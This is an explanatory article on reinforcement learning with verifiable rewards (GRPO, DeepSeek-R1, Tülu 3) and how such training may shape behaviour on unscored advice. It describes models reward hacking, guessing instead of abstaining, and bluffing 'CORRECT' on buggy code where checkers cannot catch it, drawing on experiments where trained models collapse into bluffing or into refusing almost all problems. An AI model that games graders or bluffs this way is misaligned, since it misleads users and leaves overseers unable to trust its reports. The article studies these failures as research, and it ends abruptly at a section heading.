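# How training on verifiable rewards shapes behavior in unverifiable domains

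## What verifiable rewards are, and the question they raise

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training language models in which a computer program scores the model's answers. The program compares a mathematical result with the known solution, or runs a piece of code against a set of tests, and training then makes the model more likely to give answers like those that passed. Since late 2024, developers have used RLVR heavily to build reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The method needs tasks whose answers a program can check, which excludes much of what people ask of language models, such as advice about a contract, a second opinion on a diagnosis, or a judgment about a business plan. Researchers disagree about how RLVR affects a model's behavior in these unverifiable domains.

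### Two sources of reward

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that its parameters determine. Pretraining on a large body of text sets those parameters. Developers then usually train the model to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers of its own instead of imitating examples. Each answer gets a score, and an optimizer adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in high-scoring answers more probable and those in low-scoring answers less probable. What the model learns depends heavily on where the scores come from.

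In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is based on human preferences. People compare answers and pick the ones they prefer, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model then scores millions of answers. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists several problems with the human data: it is expensive to collect, raters may lack expertise in the subject, they share no common standard, and their preferences conflict. The reward model also only approximates the raters' preferences, and over long training the model being trained tends to drift toward answers where the approximation fails. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task.

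RLVR replaces the reward model with a program. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the reward in its usual form:

R = 1 if the extracted answer matches the reference answer, and R = 0 otherwise.

Extracting the answer is fiddly, so developers instruct the model to put it in a fixed place, such as a box at the end. For code, R depends on whether the program passes its tests. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, describes the difference as a change of judge, from the learned judge that preference training uses to teach taste to a unit test or an exact match in RLVR. Such a check doesn't reward a confident tone, but it also covers very little of the response. The explanation, the caveats and any admission of doubt have no effect on R as long as the boxed answer stays the same.

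### From DeepSeekMath to DeepSeek-R1

In February 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced the training algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The older standard algorithm, PPO, trains a value model alongside the language model, often of similar size, to estimate the score an answer should get. GRPO replaces the value model with the average score of a group of sampled answers to the same question. On a model with 7 billion parameters, this training raised accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. The scores still came from a learned reward model, but that model was trained on labels for whether answers were correct, not whether people liked them.

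*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, November 2024) introduced the name RLVR and described an openly documented training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. The recipe kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The training set held roughly 30,000 prompts: GSM8K problems, MATH problems, and instructions with a constraint that a program can test, such as a required word count. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had already trained on checked mathematics and on the results of running code. They made this kind of training one stage in building a general-purpose assistant, using PPO rather than GRPO. When they tried adding a reward model's scores to the verification reward, the results got noisier.

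In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported on R1-Zero, a model trained at scale with GRPO and program-based scoring directly after pretraining, without SFT. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking with them in large runs. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 sampled answers each, and the reward was the sum of a correctness score and a format score. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers grew much longer, and the model increasingly rechecked its work or tried another approach, though the reward did not score either behavior. Some of the added length may be an artifact. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) traces part of it to a term in the GRPO formula that divides by answer length, so that a long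 wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short one.

R1-Zero was hard to read, mixed English with Chinese, and did poorly at writing and open-domain questions, so DeepSeek built the released model, R1, through a longer process. The pipeline began with SFT on a few thousand conversational examples (a cold start), followed by reinforcement learning, more SFT that included non-reasoning data, and a second round of reinforcement learning. In that last round, programs scored mathematics, code and logic, while learned reward models scored helpfulness and safety on general prompts. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer exposure risked reward hacking. The helpfulness model reflected human approval rather indirectly, since another DeepSeek model chose the winners in its 66,000 preference pairs.

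It is therefore hard to use R1 to study how verifiable rewards affect advice. Its advice reflects imitation, learned preferences and training on checked mathematics, and researchers can't separate their effects by studying only the finished model.

### One training step, worked

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains GRPO with an example in which a model attempts the same problem eight times. Two attempts are right, five are wrong, and in one the model answers "I don't know". Each right answer earns a reward of 1 and the other attempts earn 0, so the group's average is 0.25. Subtracting that average from each reward gives the advantage, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each attempt.

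| Attempt | How many | Reward | Reward minus average | Also divided by 0.433 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | 2 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Wrong answer | 5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The last column shows GRPO in its original form, which also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here √(2 × 6)/8 = 0.433. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division and uses the values in the column before. The division gives more weight to questions that the model rarely solves. A lone success among eight would get +2.65, against +1.73 for each of two successes. GRPO also limits the size of each update and usually penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

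Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. If the model reaches a right answer through a muddled argument, or makes a false remark along the way, those tokens get +0.75 too. Over many questions, whatever tends to accompany right answers becomes more common, whether or not it helped to produce them.

"I don't know" gets the same −0.25 as a confident error, which is the starting point of the argument that this kind of scoring rewards guessing. But training discourages "I don't know" only on questions that the model sometimes gets right. If all eight attempts fail, the average reward and every advantage are zero, so training neither discourages nor encourages "I don't know" on that question. Groups in which every advantage is zero are common. Bay and Yearick calculate that with eight attempts per question, 44% of the groups on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, would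 be all right or all wrong.

### What might carry over

People often approve of work that they can't judge. A patient can tell whether an explanation sounds careful, but usually not whether it is correct. Training on approval may then teach a model to sound careful, and as the model gets better, fewer people can tell its careful-sounding answers from correct ones. One response is to use verifiable rewards, which train the model only on what a program can check, since a wrong sum stays wrong however well the model presents it. But the trained model also answers questions about contracts, symptoms and grief, and nobody has checked what it learned to do there.

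Skills learned from verifiable rewards might carry over to unverifiable domains. A model that has learned to break a problem into parts, for example, could do the same with a business plan. There is some evidence of transfer between similar tasks. The *DeepSeekMath* model trained on questions related to GSM8K and MATH, and it also improved on two Chinese-language benchmarks, from 73.2% to 79.6% on one and from 84.6% to 88.8% on the other. Both benchmarks consist of math problems with an answer key, so this is evidence of transfer only between verifiable tasks.

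Bad habits might spread as well. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu et al., 2025) describes an "RLVR tax", in which models admit ignorance less often, make more confident errors, follow instructions less closely and become more vulnerable to misuse. Tu, Wu and colleagues don't consider these effects inevitable or unique to RLVR, since similar patterns follow reasoning-heavy SFT and RLHF. Gaming the grader could also carry over if a model that has learned to satisfy weak tests treats people's requests the same way.

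Alternatively, the good habits could transfer. A model whose reward depended on catching its own mistakes may keep looking for them when its answers aren't scored, and the rechecking that appeared in R1-Zero is a habit one would want in an adviser. It is harder to say whether rechecking amounts to care. It helps when an argument contains a definite error, but advice often goes wrong in other ways, for instance by overlooking something the person didn't mention.

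Training on verifiable rewards may also have little effect outside the trained tasks, which is roughly what Lambert and colleagues found. Their 8-billion-parameter model improved on all three trained benchmarks, with GSM8K rising from 84.3 to 87.6, but its average over the whole test suite rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 56.1 to 55.0, and its safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. At 70 billion parameters, the average went from 75.9 to 76.0. They trained the models lightly by later standards, and when they let the model drift further from its starting point, the average scores usually dropped. R1-Zero was trained far more heavily and was still weak at writing.

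A model may get better at reasoning and worse at admitting ignorance in the same training run, and one that bluffs on trivia may be careful about code. Findings conflict even on the narrow question of hallucination, meaning false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and cites one group that found that SFT followed by RLVR reduces hallucination, while either stage alone tends to increase it. Another group found that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after SFT. Hu and colleagues lean towards the view that reasoning models hallucinate more, but describe the effect of the full pipeline as still debated.

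### Measuring conduct without an answer key

Part of the disagreement arises because quality is hard to measure in unverifiable domains. If there were an easy, reliable test of good advice, advice would be a verifiable domain and developers could train on it directly. Researchers instead have to use indirect measures, and each of them leaves something out.

The most common test is a factual question whose answer the grader has and the model doesn't. It gives exact numbers for errors and for abstentions, where the model declines to answer. But a trivia question is checkable, which makes it closer to the training problems than to a request for advice, so good behavior on it may not extend to unverifiable tasks. Models may also have seen the questions in their training data, and then the test measures memory. The result also depends on how unanswered questions are scored. Tu and colleagues report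 that on one set of factual questions, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model V3 left 480 items unanswered and R1 left 81. R1 was also more accurate on the items that both attempted, 34.6% against 27.5%, but its accuracy on the items only it attempted was modest. A benchmark that counts only right answers would favor R1, but if wrong answers are penalized, the ranking depends on the size of the penalty.

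Unanswerable questions test abstention more directly. The researcher removes a needed fact from a problem, or asks about something that doesn't exist, and the model should notice that the question can't be answered. These tests need answerable questions mixed in, because otherwise a model that refused everything would score perfectly. They also draw a sharper line between answerable and unanswerable questions than exists in practice. For example, the question of whether to leave a job has a partial answer, and a good response gives that part and says where it stops. A test that accepts only "this cannot be answered" doesn't measure that skill.

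Expert rubrics come closest to a verifiable reward. A specialist lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain, and a grader marks each item. Some developers now also use the marks as a training reward. The list gives graders a common standard, which preference raters lack, but it covers only what the specialist thought of in advance. A long answer can collect points by mentioning everything, including things it should have dismissed, and an invented detail loses no points unless an item forbids it. Specialists also disagree, most of all on questions where judgment matters.

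Often the grader is itself a language model that applies a rubric or chooses the better of two answers. This is practical for thousands of open-ended conversations, but it brings back the problem that verifiable rewards were meant to avoid, since a model judge may also prefer the answer that sounds right. Irrelevant details can also affect its choices. When DeepSeek-AI used a model judge to label preference pairs, it asked for four verdicts on each pair with the order of the answers shuffled, discarded near-ties, and balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers to keep position and length from deciding the outcome. Tu and colleagues warn that changing the random seed, the placement of the instructions or the order of the options can move a judge's scores by as much as the improvements that papers report. They recommend rerunning a judge with altered prompts and adversarial inputs, and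 publishing how much its scores change and how often different judges agree.

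## Theory: why paying for right answers can teach guessing and bluffing

Suppose a model's best guess at a question has a 25% chance of being right. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, guessing earns 0.25 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Training that raises the score therefore favors guessing. It would favor a guess with a 5% chance too, because a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know".

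### Guessing on 1-or-0 tests

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this comparison to explain why hallucinations survive the training stages that developers hope will remove them. Their formal result covers any grader that gives each answer 1 or 0 and every abstention 0. The test-taker knows only how likely the grader is to accept each answer. Some answer always has a chance of scoring and an abstention has none, so abstaining is never the best response.

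Kalai and colleagues call the proof trivial, but it matters because such graders are common. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades open-ended answers from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still score an admission of ignorance below a passable answer that contains a false statement. Developers who compare models on these benchmarks will tend to prefer the one that guesses.

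*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary for general readers, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Accuracy alone puts o4-mini ahead by two points and hides the fact that it was wrong almost three times as often. Deducting a twentieth of a point for each error would be enough to reverse the order. The two models differ in many ways besides their willingness to guess, so this comparison can't show why o4-mini so rarely abstained.

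The argument also depends on models being unsure, which Kalai and colleagues trace to pretraining. A stranger's birthday, unlike spelling, follows no pattern that a model can learn. They prove that for arbitrary facts like this, a well-calibrated pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), still argues that pretraining creates the errors and that accuracy scores then reward unwarranted guessing. Kalai and colleagues don't conclude that hallucination is inevitable, since a model can always abstain.

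Their account of what happens after pretraining is mainly about benchmarks, which influence a model through its developers' choices. RLVR makes the connection more direct because the 1-or-0 grade is itself the training reward, and training experiments have found that models abstain less after it. But the pressure to guess varies a lot between questions, since a GRPO group has no effect if every answer in it fails. Suppose a group contains one "I don't know" and seven guesses. If each guess has a 25% chance of being right, at least one will be right about 87% of the time. If the question is a stranger's birthday and each guess has one chance in 365, the chance of at least one right answer is about 2%. So where the pressure is strong, trying is often reasonable. Whether the model also becomes more willing to make up birthdays depends on how far the habit of guessing spreads, which can't be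 determined from the scoring argument.

### Stating a confidence target

Kalai and colleagues propose that a test should state a confidence target t in its instructions. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but an error now costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability c of being right, answering earns on average

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives c(1 − t) − (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c − t. Answering therefore has a higher average score than abstaining exactly when c is greater than t. The table gives the average score for answering at three levels of confidence.

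| Target t | Cost of an error | 25% confident | 60% confident | 95% confident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary test) | 0 | +0.25 | +0.60 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.50 | +0.20 | +0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.00 | −0.60 | +0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.50 | −3.00 | +0.50 |

(The paper's text gives the cost at t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Some school examinations have long deducted marks for wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the confidence target t, and they want mainstream benchmarks to adopt this practice, because a few specialist hallucination tests won't outweigh the many that reward guessing. Stating the target also makes the test fairer. If the penalty for an error is hidden, either a cautious model or a bold one can score higher, depending on a number that neither was given. If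 the target is stated, the best policy is always to answer when confidence exceeds t and otherwise abstain. Another remedy is to have the model state a probability and score that number directly, for example with the Brier score.

Penalties can also be too harsh. IBM Think quotes Kate Soule, who directs technical product management for IBM's Granite models, making the point that a model that says "I don't know" to everything isn't useful either. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" leave out much of what an honest adviser does. People signal doubt by hedging, omitting a detail or asking a question back, and some errors matter far more than others.

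A more basic limit is that a penalty for errors works only if the grader can detect them, and some false claims pass every available check.

### Bluffing where the checker can't follow

Suppose a model has to say whether a Python function is correct. If it answers BUGGY, it can supply a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, and a program can run the function on that input to confirm the claim. If it answers CORRECT, no test can confirm it, since a function may pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. A reward based on tests will therefore also reward bluffing, where the model answers CORRECT for a buggy function and the tests miss the bug.

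Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, ask when reinforcement learning will teach a model to bluff. Their basic prediction uses three quantities:

- b is the reward for the unchecked verdict, CORRECT.
- r is the reward for BUGGY with a counterexample that the checker accepts. A rejected counterexample earns 0.
- p is the rate at which the checker accepts the model's counterexamples on buggy programs.

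On a buggy program, a bluff earns b every time. An honest attempt earns r with probability p, or pr on average. Suppose a GRPO group of n answers to one buggy program contains k bluffs and n − k attempts. The group's expected average reward is then (kb + (n − k)pr)/n. Subtracting it from what each kind of answer earns gives the expected advantages:

- for a bluff, (n − k)/n × (b − pr)
- for an attempt, k/n × (pr − b)

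In any group that contains both honest attempts and bluffs, training favors the attempts if pr is larger than b and the bluffs if b is larger than pr.

As an example of the rule, suppose r = 1, p = 0.6, and a group of eight answers contains two bluffs and six attempts.

| b | pr/b | Group average | Advantage of a bluff | Average advantage of an attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.625 | +0.075 | −0.025 |
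| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.575 | −0.075 | +0.025 |

The model is equally skilled in both rows, and six in ten of its counterexamples are valid. Training still moves it toward calling buggy programs correct when b is 0.7, but toward reporting the bugs when b is 0.5.

Abstention fits the same formula with the roles reversed. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. Because GRPO subtracts the group average, we can add λ to every reward without changing the result, which makes the rewards 1 + λ, λ and 0. "I don't know" is then the certain option, with b = λ, and answering is the attempt, with r = 1 + λ. The break-even point pr/b = 1 falls at λ = p/(1 − p), which has the same form as the penalty for a confidence target. Both are versions of Chow's 1970 rule for when a classifier should decline to classify.

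### Two corrections to the rule

The baseline rule treats p as fixed, but training changes it. In the group with b = 0.7, a valid counterexample earns 1 against an average of 0.625, an advantage of +0.375, while an invalid one has an advantage of −0.625. Training therefore raises p by making valid counterexamples more common and invalid ones rarer, even as it shifts the model from attempts to bluffs. The race in the paper's title is between p passing 0.7 and the attempts disappearing. If p passes 0.7 first, pr/b passes 1 and training shifts the model back toward attempts. If the attempts disappear first, training has none left to reinforce, and the model keeps bluffing.

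The baseline rule also leaves out the correct programs. There, CORRECT is the right answer and earns b, while BUGGY earns nothing, because no counterexample exists. Training on correct programs properly pushes the model toward CORRECT, but the same parameters produce its verdicts on buggy programs, so the push spills over. Bottman and Oblomkov derive a fuller condition for a training step to make the model more honest:

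pr/b > 1 + κ

Here p is a weighted average over buggy programs, with the most weight on those where the model's verdict varies most. The term κ is the pull from correct programs, which on the code task equals s × W_o/W_t. W_o and W_t are the sums of h(1 − h) over correct and buggy programs respectively, where h is the probability that the model calls a program buggy. A program contributes 0.25 if its verdict is a coin flip and 0 if it always gets the same verdict. The coupling s measures how much training on a correct program affects the verdicts for buggy programs, relative to training on another buggy program. If s is 0, the model handles the two kinds of program independently, and if s is 1, an update moves every verdict alike.

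For a 3-billion-parameter coding model, Bottman and Oblomkov measured s at 0.89 and W_o/W_t at 1.04 before reinforcement learning, which puts κ at about 0.92. The example with pr/b = 1.2 would therefore start below 1 + κ, and the model would at first bluff more. As the model becomes nearly unanimous on correct programs, W_o shrinks and so does κ. The ratio pr/b then exceeds 1 + κ, and honesty should recover if any attempts remain.

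### Testing the rule

Bottman and Oblomkov tested these predictions on models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, using GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Most runs used Datalog, a simple logic language in which researchers can generate as many problems as they want. Each problem lists facts and if-then rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. The model answers DERIVABLE with a proof, or UNDERIVABLE with a list of everything that does follow. A program can check both the proof and the list exactly, but the reward deliberately gives 0.6 for DERIVABLE without a valid proof, so that DERIVABLE stands in for CORRECT.

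For the code task, buggy versions of short Python exercises were made by changing one thing in each, such as n − 1 to n − 2 in the formula for the nth term of a sequence. Two models were trained on these, and a third was trained for the abstention task on grade-school math problems from GSM8K.

They measure honesty as the share of buggy programs that the model calls buggy, or of underivable goals that it calls underivable. A run survives if this share is at least 60% at the end and collapses if it is at most 20%. For abstention, the share is the proportion of problems that the model answers, so in a collapsed run the model claims ignorance on at least 80% of problems. The table shows where the outcome changed, with p measured before the run.

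| Task and starting model | p | Nearest ratio pr/b at which every run collapsed | Nearest ratio pr/b at which every run survived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Datalog, proofs two levels deep | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after extra training on checked answers | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, proofs three levels deep | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after extra training on checked answers | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
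| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Abstention, GSM8K | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 had collapsed by the end of training, and Bottman and Oblomkov got that result without fitting a constant. The rule is less reliable below 1, where some runs survived. The code results are also less clear, because at a ratio of 1.25 both coding models fell almost to zero and were still recovering when training stopped. Most figures in the table rest on one or two runs.

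To test whether rising skill explains why some runs survived at ratios below 1, the researchers ran a control on Datalog called the lottery, which gives r at random with probability equal to the starting p, whether or not the evidence is valid. Its expected payoff initially matches the checker's, but improving doesn't raise it. In nine pairs of runs below the threshold, all the lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checked runs survived, two collapsed and two ended in between. At a ratio of 0.95, four checked runs sank as low as 6% honest and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, while the four lottery runs ended at 0 or 1%. Acceptance of the model's evidence rose by 12 points in the checked runs. About 11 of those points came from real improvement and the rest from the model attempting easier problems.

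Near the threshold, the outcome depends on chance. Two checked runs at a ratio of 0.93 looked alike for the first 30 steps, but one recovered to 76% while the other was at 35% when training ended. Bottman and Oblomkov simulated the race and predicted that each of three checked models had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving on the deeper proofs at a ratio of 0.92. They recorded this prediction before running the models. None survived, although all three stayed more honest than their lottery counterparts.

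The pull from the other class appeared as an early dip. On the easier Datalog problems at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to 84–94%, then recovered to 94–98%. On code at 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the Qwen model called buggy fell from 66% to zero and had recovered only to 39% by step 100. When the researchers removed the correct programs from training, the dip disappeared and the model called 92% of buggy programs buggy by step 10, but by step 30 it was also calling every correct program buggy.

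A milder form of that side effect appears when the reward for honesty is too high. Updates on buggy programs also affect how the model judges correct ones. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted from the measured couplings that the model would start to report bugs that aren't there above a ratio of about 2.2. At a ratio of 2, the two coding models still called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct, close to their starting rates. At 3, they called only 45% and 52% correct and reported bugs in the rest. The honesty score doesn't capture this because it counts only buggy programs, on which the models scored 93% and 87%.

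Giving no reward for CORRECT doesn't solve the problem on code. A model would then have no reason to give that verdict on any program, and training on the buggy programs would push it to call the correct ones buggy too. The approach does work on Datalog, because both verdicts come with evidence that a program can check. When the researchers rewarded only valid proofs and valid lists, the models stayed between 90% and 99.5% honest.

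### When the penalty for errors is too high

The abstention runs test whether a penalty for wrong answers, in the style of Kalai and colleagues, works as a training reward. The model's accuracy on GSM8K was 0.701 when it answered, which puts the break-even penalty at 2.34 points. At a quarter of the break-even penalty, the model abstained on 1% of problems in one run and 3% in another, compared with 2% before training. At four times the break-even penalty, about 9.4 points, it abstained on at least 99% of problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

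A penalty of 9.4 is close to the formula's 9 points for a 90% confidence target. In theory, a model under that penalty should answer the problems it always solves and decline the rest. The trained model instead tended to answer or decline all problems together. A run at 1.25 times the break-even penalty was more selective. The model answered 94% of the time, abstaining on 11% of the problems it had often failed and 1% of the others. Its accuracy had risen past the 75% needed to make answering worthwhile, much as in the Datalog runs that recovered.

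This doesn't count against the proposal as Kalai and colleagues intend it, which is for grading tests that state the target in the question. The prompt in these runs told the model to say "I don't know" if it wasn't sure, but didn't state a penalty. A developer who uses the same formula as a reward, however, needs to know the model's current accuracy, or training may teach the model to stop giving correct answers as well as wrong ones.

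### A training schedule, and what a collapsed model still represents

The race suggests a way to train at a ratio that would normally end in bluffing. The developer first trains with the checker at a ratio well above 1 until the model's evidence improves and its verdicts on the other class settle. Once p is high enough to keep pr/b above 1 at the harsher target ratio, the developer cuts the reward to reach that ratio.

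On the deeper Datalog proofs, Bottman and Oblomkov first trained for 200 steps in which they rewarded only valid evidence, which raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. They then lowered the reward to a level where the original model's ratio was 0.92. Three runs stayed at least 67% honest throughout and ended between 78% and 82%. In three runs trained at the lower level from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and ended between 20% and 47%. All three successful runs started from the same pretrained model, so they provide little evidence of how reliably the first 200 steps work.

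Ten models that had collapsed into calling every problem derivable still had internal activations that distinguished derivable from underivable problems. The researchers had fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to separate the two kinds of problem before reinforcement learning. When they applied the unchanged probe to the collapsed models, it ranked a pair of problems, one of each kind, in the right order 92% to 99% of the time.

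Bottman and Oblomkov take this as evidence that the collapse is bluffing. It does rule out one other explanation, that the model forgot how to do the task. But the activations for underivable problems had moved so far toward the derivable side that the probe, at its original cutoff, misclassified between 55% and 98% of these problems. A linear probe also shows only that the activations contain information, which the model may not use when it answers.

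### From trained tasks to unverifiable ones

Both arguments describe incentives, which matter only as far as training acts on them. Kalai and colleagues work out what a perfect test-taker would do, but they don't train a model to check whether it behaves that way. Bottman and Oblomkov do train models, but small ones, for 30 to 200 steps. Their formula is a first-order approximation for a single step, and it assumes GRPO without division by the standard deviation. They calculate that including the division would lower the threshold on the easier Datalog task to a ratio of about 0.77, but they haven't tested this.

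They also built their rewards to contain an unchecked verdict. For code, they chose not to run hidden tests that would have exposed every buggy program, so that each bug would stand in for one that real tests miss. Ordinary RLVR on mathematics has no such verdict, because the program compares every final answer with the known solution. Something like b appears when a test suite has gaps, or when a reward gives partial credit for a well-formed but wrong counterexample or points for abstaining. The rule can't predict which way a particular commercial model will go unless we know how large b and p are in its training.

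The experiments also measure honesty only on the task that the model trained on. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't ask a model that had learned to approve buggy programs about a contract or a symptom. Advice has no checker to accept or reject an attempt, so the formula has no p for it. The coupling s is the closest the theory comes to describing how behavior spreads, but they measured it only between two halves of the same task, where an update on one kind of program changed the verdict on the other kind almost as much as on its own.

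## Theory: how a habit learned on checked tasks could spread

A language model uses the same parameters to fix a program and to answer a question about a lease, so a training step on code can also change its answers about leases. How much they change depends on how much internal computation the two tasks share. Learning Python syntax probably has little effect on the lease answers, but a habit of rereading the question before answering could affect both tasks.

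A rewarded answer doesn't determine which habit the model learns from it. If a model rereads its code, fixes a mistake and passes the tests, training makes that text more likely by strengthening whatever computation produced it. That computation might have been a trick for Python loops, a general habit of checking work before giving an answer, or a guess about what the tests look for. Each would have produced the same text and earned the same reward.

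*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes this as underspecification. It argues that a clean program and a brittle one written to pass the tests can get the same score, and that a given reward is compatible with even more motivations than actions. "Motivations" here are high-level features inside the model that stay partly the same across situations, and the term doesn't imply that the model feels anything. The essay concedes that they may be an interpretation that people project onto patterns of action.

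### The behavioral selection model

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has proposed a behavioral selection model to predict which patterns of thought training will strengthen. In this model, training favors a pattern to the extent that the pattern causes its own reinforcement, by leading to behavior that earns reward and so to an update that strengthens the pattern. The model also weights each pattern by how likely it was before reinforcement learning, because training can't strengthen a pattern that never occurs.

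Careful checking is one habit that could spread. On a math problem, rechecking a step sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one, so attempts that include it score better on average. If training strengthens a general habit of checking, then a model asked whether to break a lease should reread the notice clause and recompute the exit fee before recommending anything. If training strengthens only a narrower habit, such as redoing arithmetic, the model may calculate the fee correctly but read the clause no more carefully than before.

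Training could also favor always producing an answer. Under a 1-or-0 reward, asking the user for more information scores 0, just as "I don't know" does. A model that carried this habit into giving advice would, for example, recommend breaking a lease without asking where the person lives or what the contract says about subletting.

The third candidate is attending to the grader, where the model works out what the checker will accept and aims for that. This raises reward most when the tests have gaps. No program checks advice, so the predicted effect there depends on whom the model treats as the judge. If that is the user, the model will write what the user is likely to approve of, which may differ from what would help. If it treats nobody as the judge, the habit may have no effect.

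The reward on a single task often can't distinguish between these three. A model that checks its code because bugs are bad may behave the same throughout training as one that checks because a grader will run the code, and then behave differently on the lease.

### Measuring how a trait spreads

The behavioral selection model gives a direction but no quantities. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an equation for the change in any trait over one training step. Let T be the average level of the trait in the model's answers to a set of prompts. For each answer, s is its score on the trait and ω is its probability after the step divided by its probability before. Then

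ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs].

The covariance is positive if the step raised the probability of answers with more of the trait. The last term covers changes in the score of a given answer, which can occur if researchers measure the trait from the model's internal activations. The term is zero for traits they can measure from the text, such as agreeing with the user. This equation is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait's average changes between generations.

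For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance simplifies to T × (m − 1), where m is the average ω among answers that have it. If 20% of answers agree with the user, and a step makes those answers 10% more likely on average, agreement rises by 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percentage points. If only 1% agree, the same 10% increase adds 0.1 points. The prompts don't have to come from the training tasks, so ΔT could also describe how a step of math training changes answers about leases.

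Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on an artificial model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, small enough that they could compute everything exactly. They gave some answers a trait that the reward ignored. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with answer quality and rarer when it was negatively correlated.

They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic, where each prompt included a hint such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the training hints were right, from 10% to 90%, and measured whether changing a wrong hint moved the model toward the new suggestion. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. The equation's estimates closely tracked this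 change.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem that the equation can predict changes in advance, because computing ω requires the model as it stands after the step. Following hints also earned reward directly in this experiment, rather than just happening to accompany success. With four options, copying a hint that is right half the time scores 0.5 on average, against 0.25 for a random pick. The test questions were arithmetic too, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model also became more deferential in conversation.

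In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It breaks down the change in how often a trait appears during reinforcement learning into the training pressures that cause it, and quantifies each one. Apollo Research reports that experiments across a range of training pipelines and models support the framework. It is meant to replace qualitative arguments about which traits will spread with measurements that people who disagree can test, and to identify the pressure behind an unwanted trait so that developers can address the cause.

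Some of what spreads is formatting. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), training with GRPO on GSM8K raised accuracy on a harder set, MATH-500, by 13 points under strict scoring, which depends on the answer's format, but by only 3 points under lenient scoring. Most of the gain therefore came from a habit of presenting answers so that a program could extract them. The internal features whose activity rose most closely with reward also responded mainly to paragraph breaks, new lines and markers between reasoning steps. The training runs were short, and longer ones may teach more than layout.

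### Variety and reward-seeking

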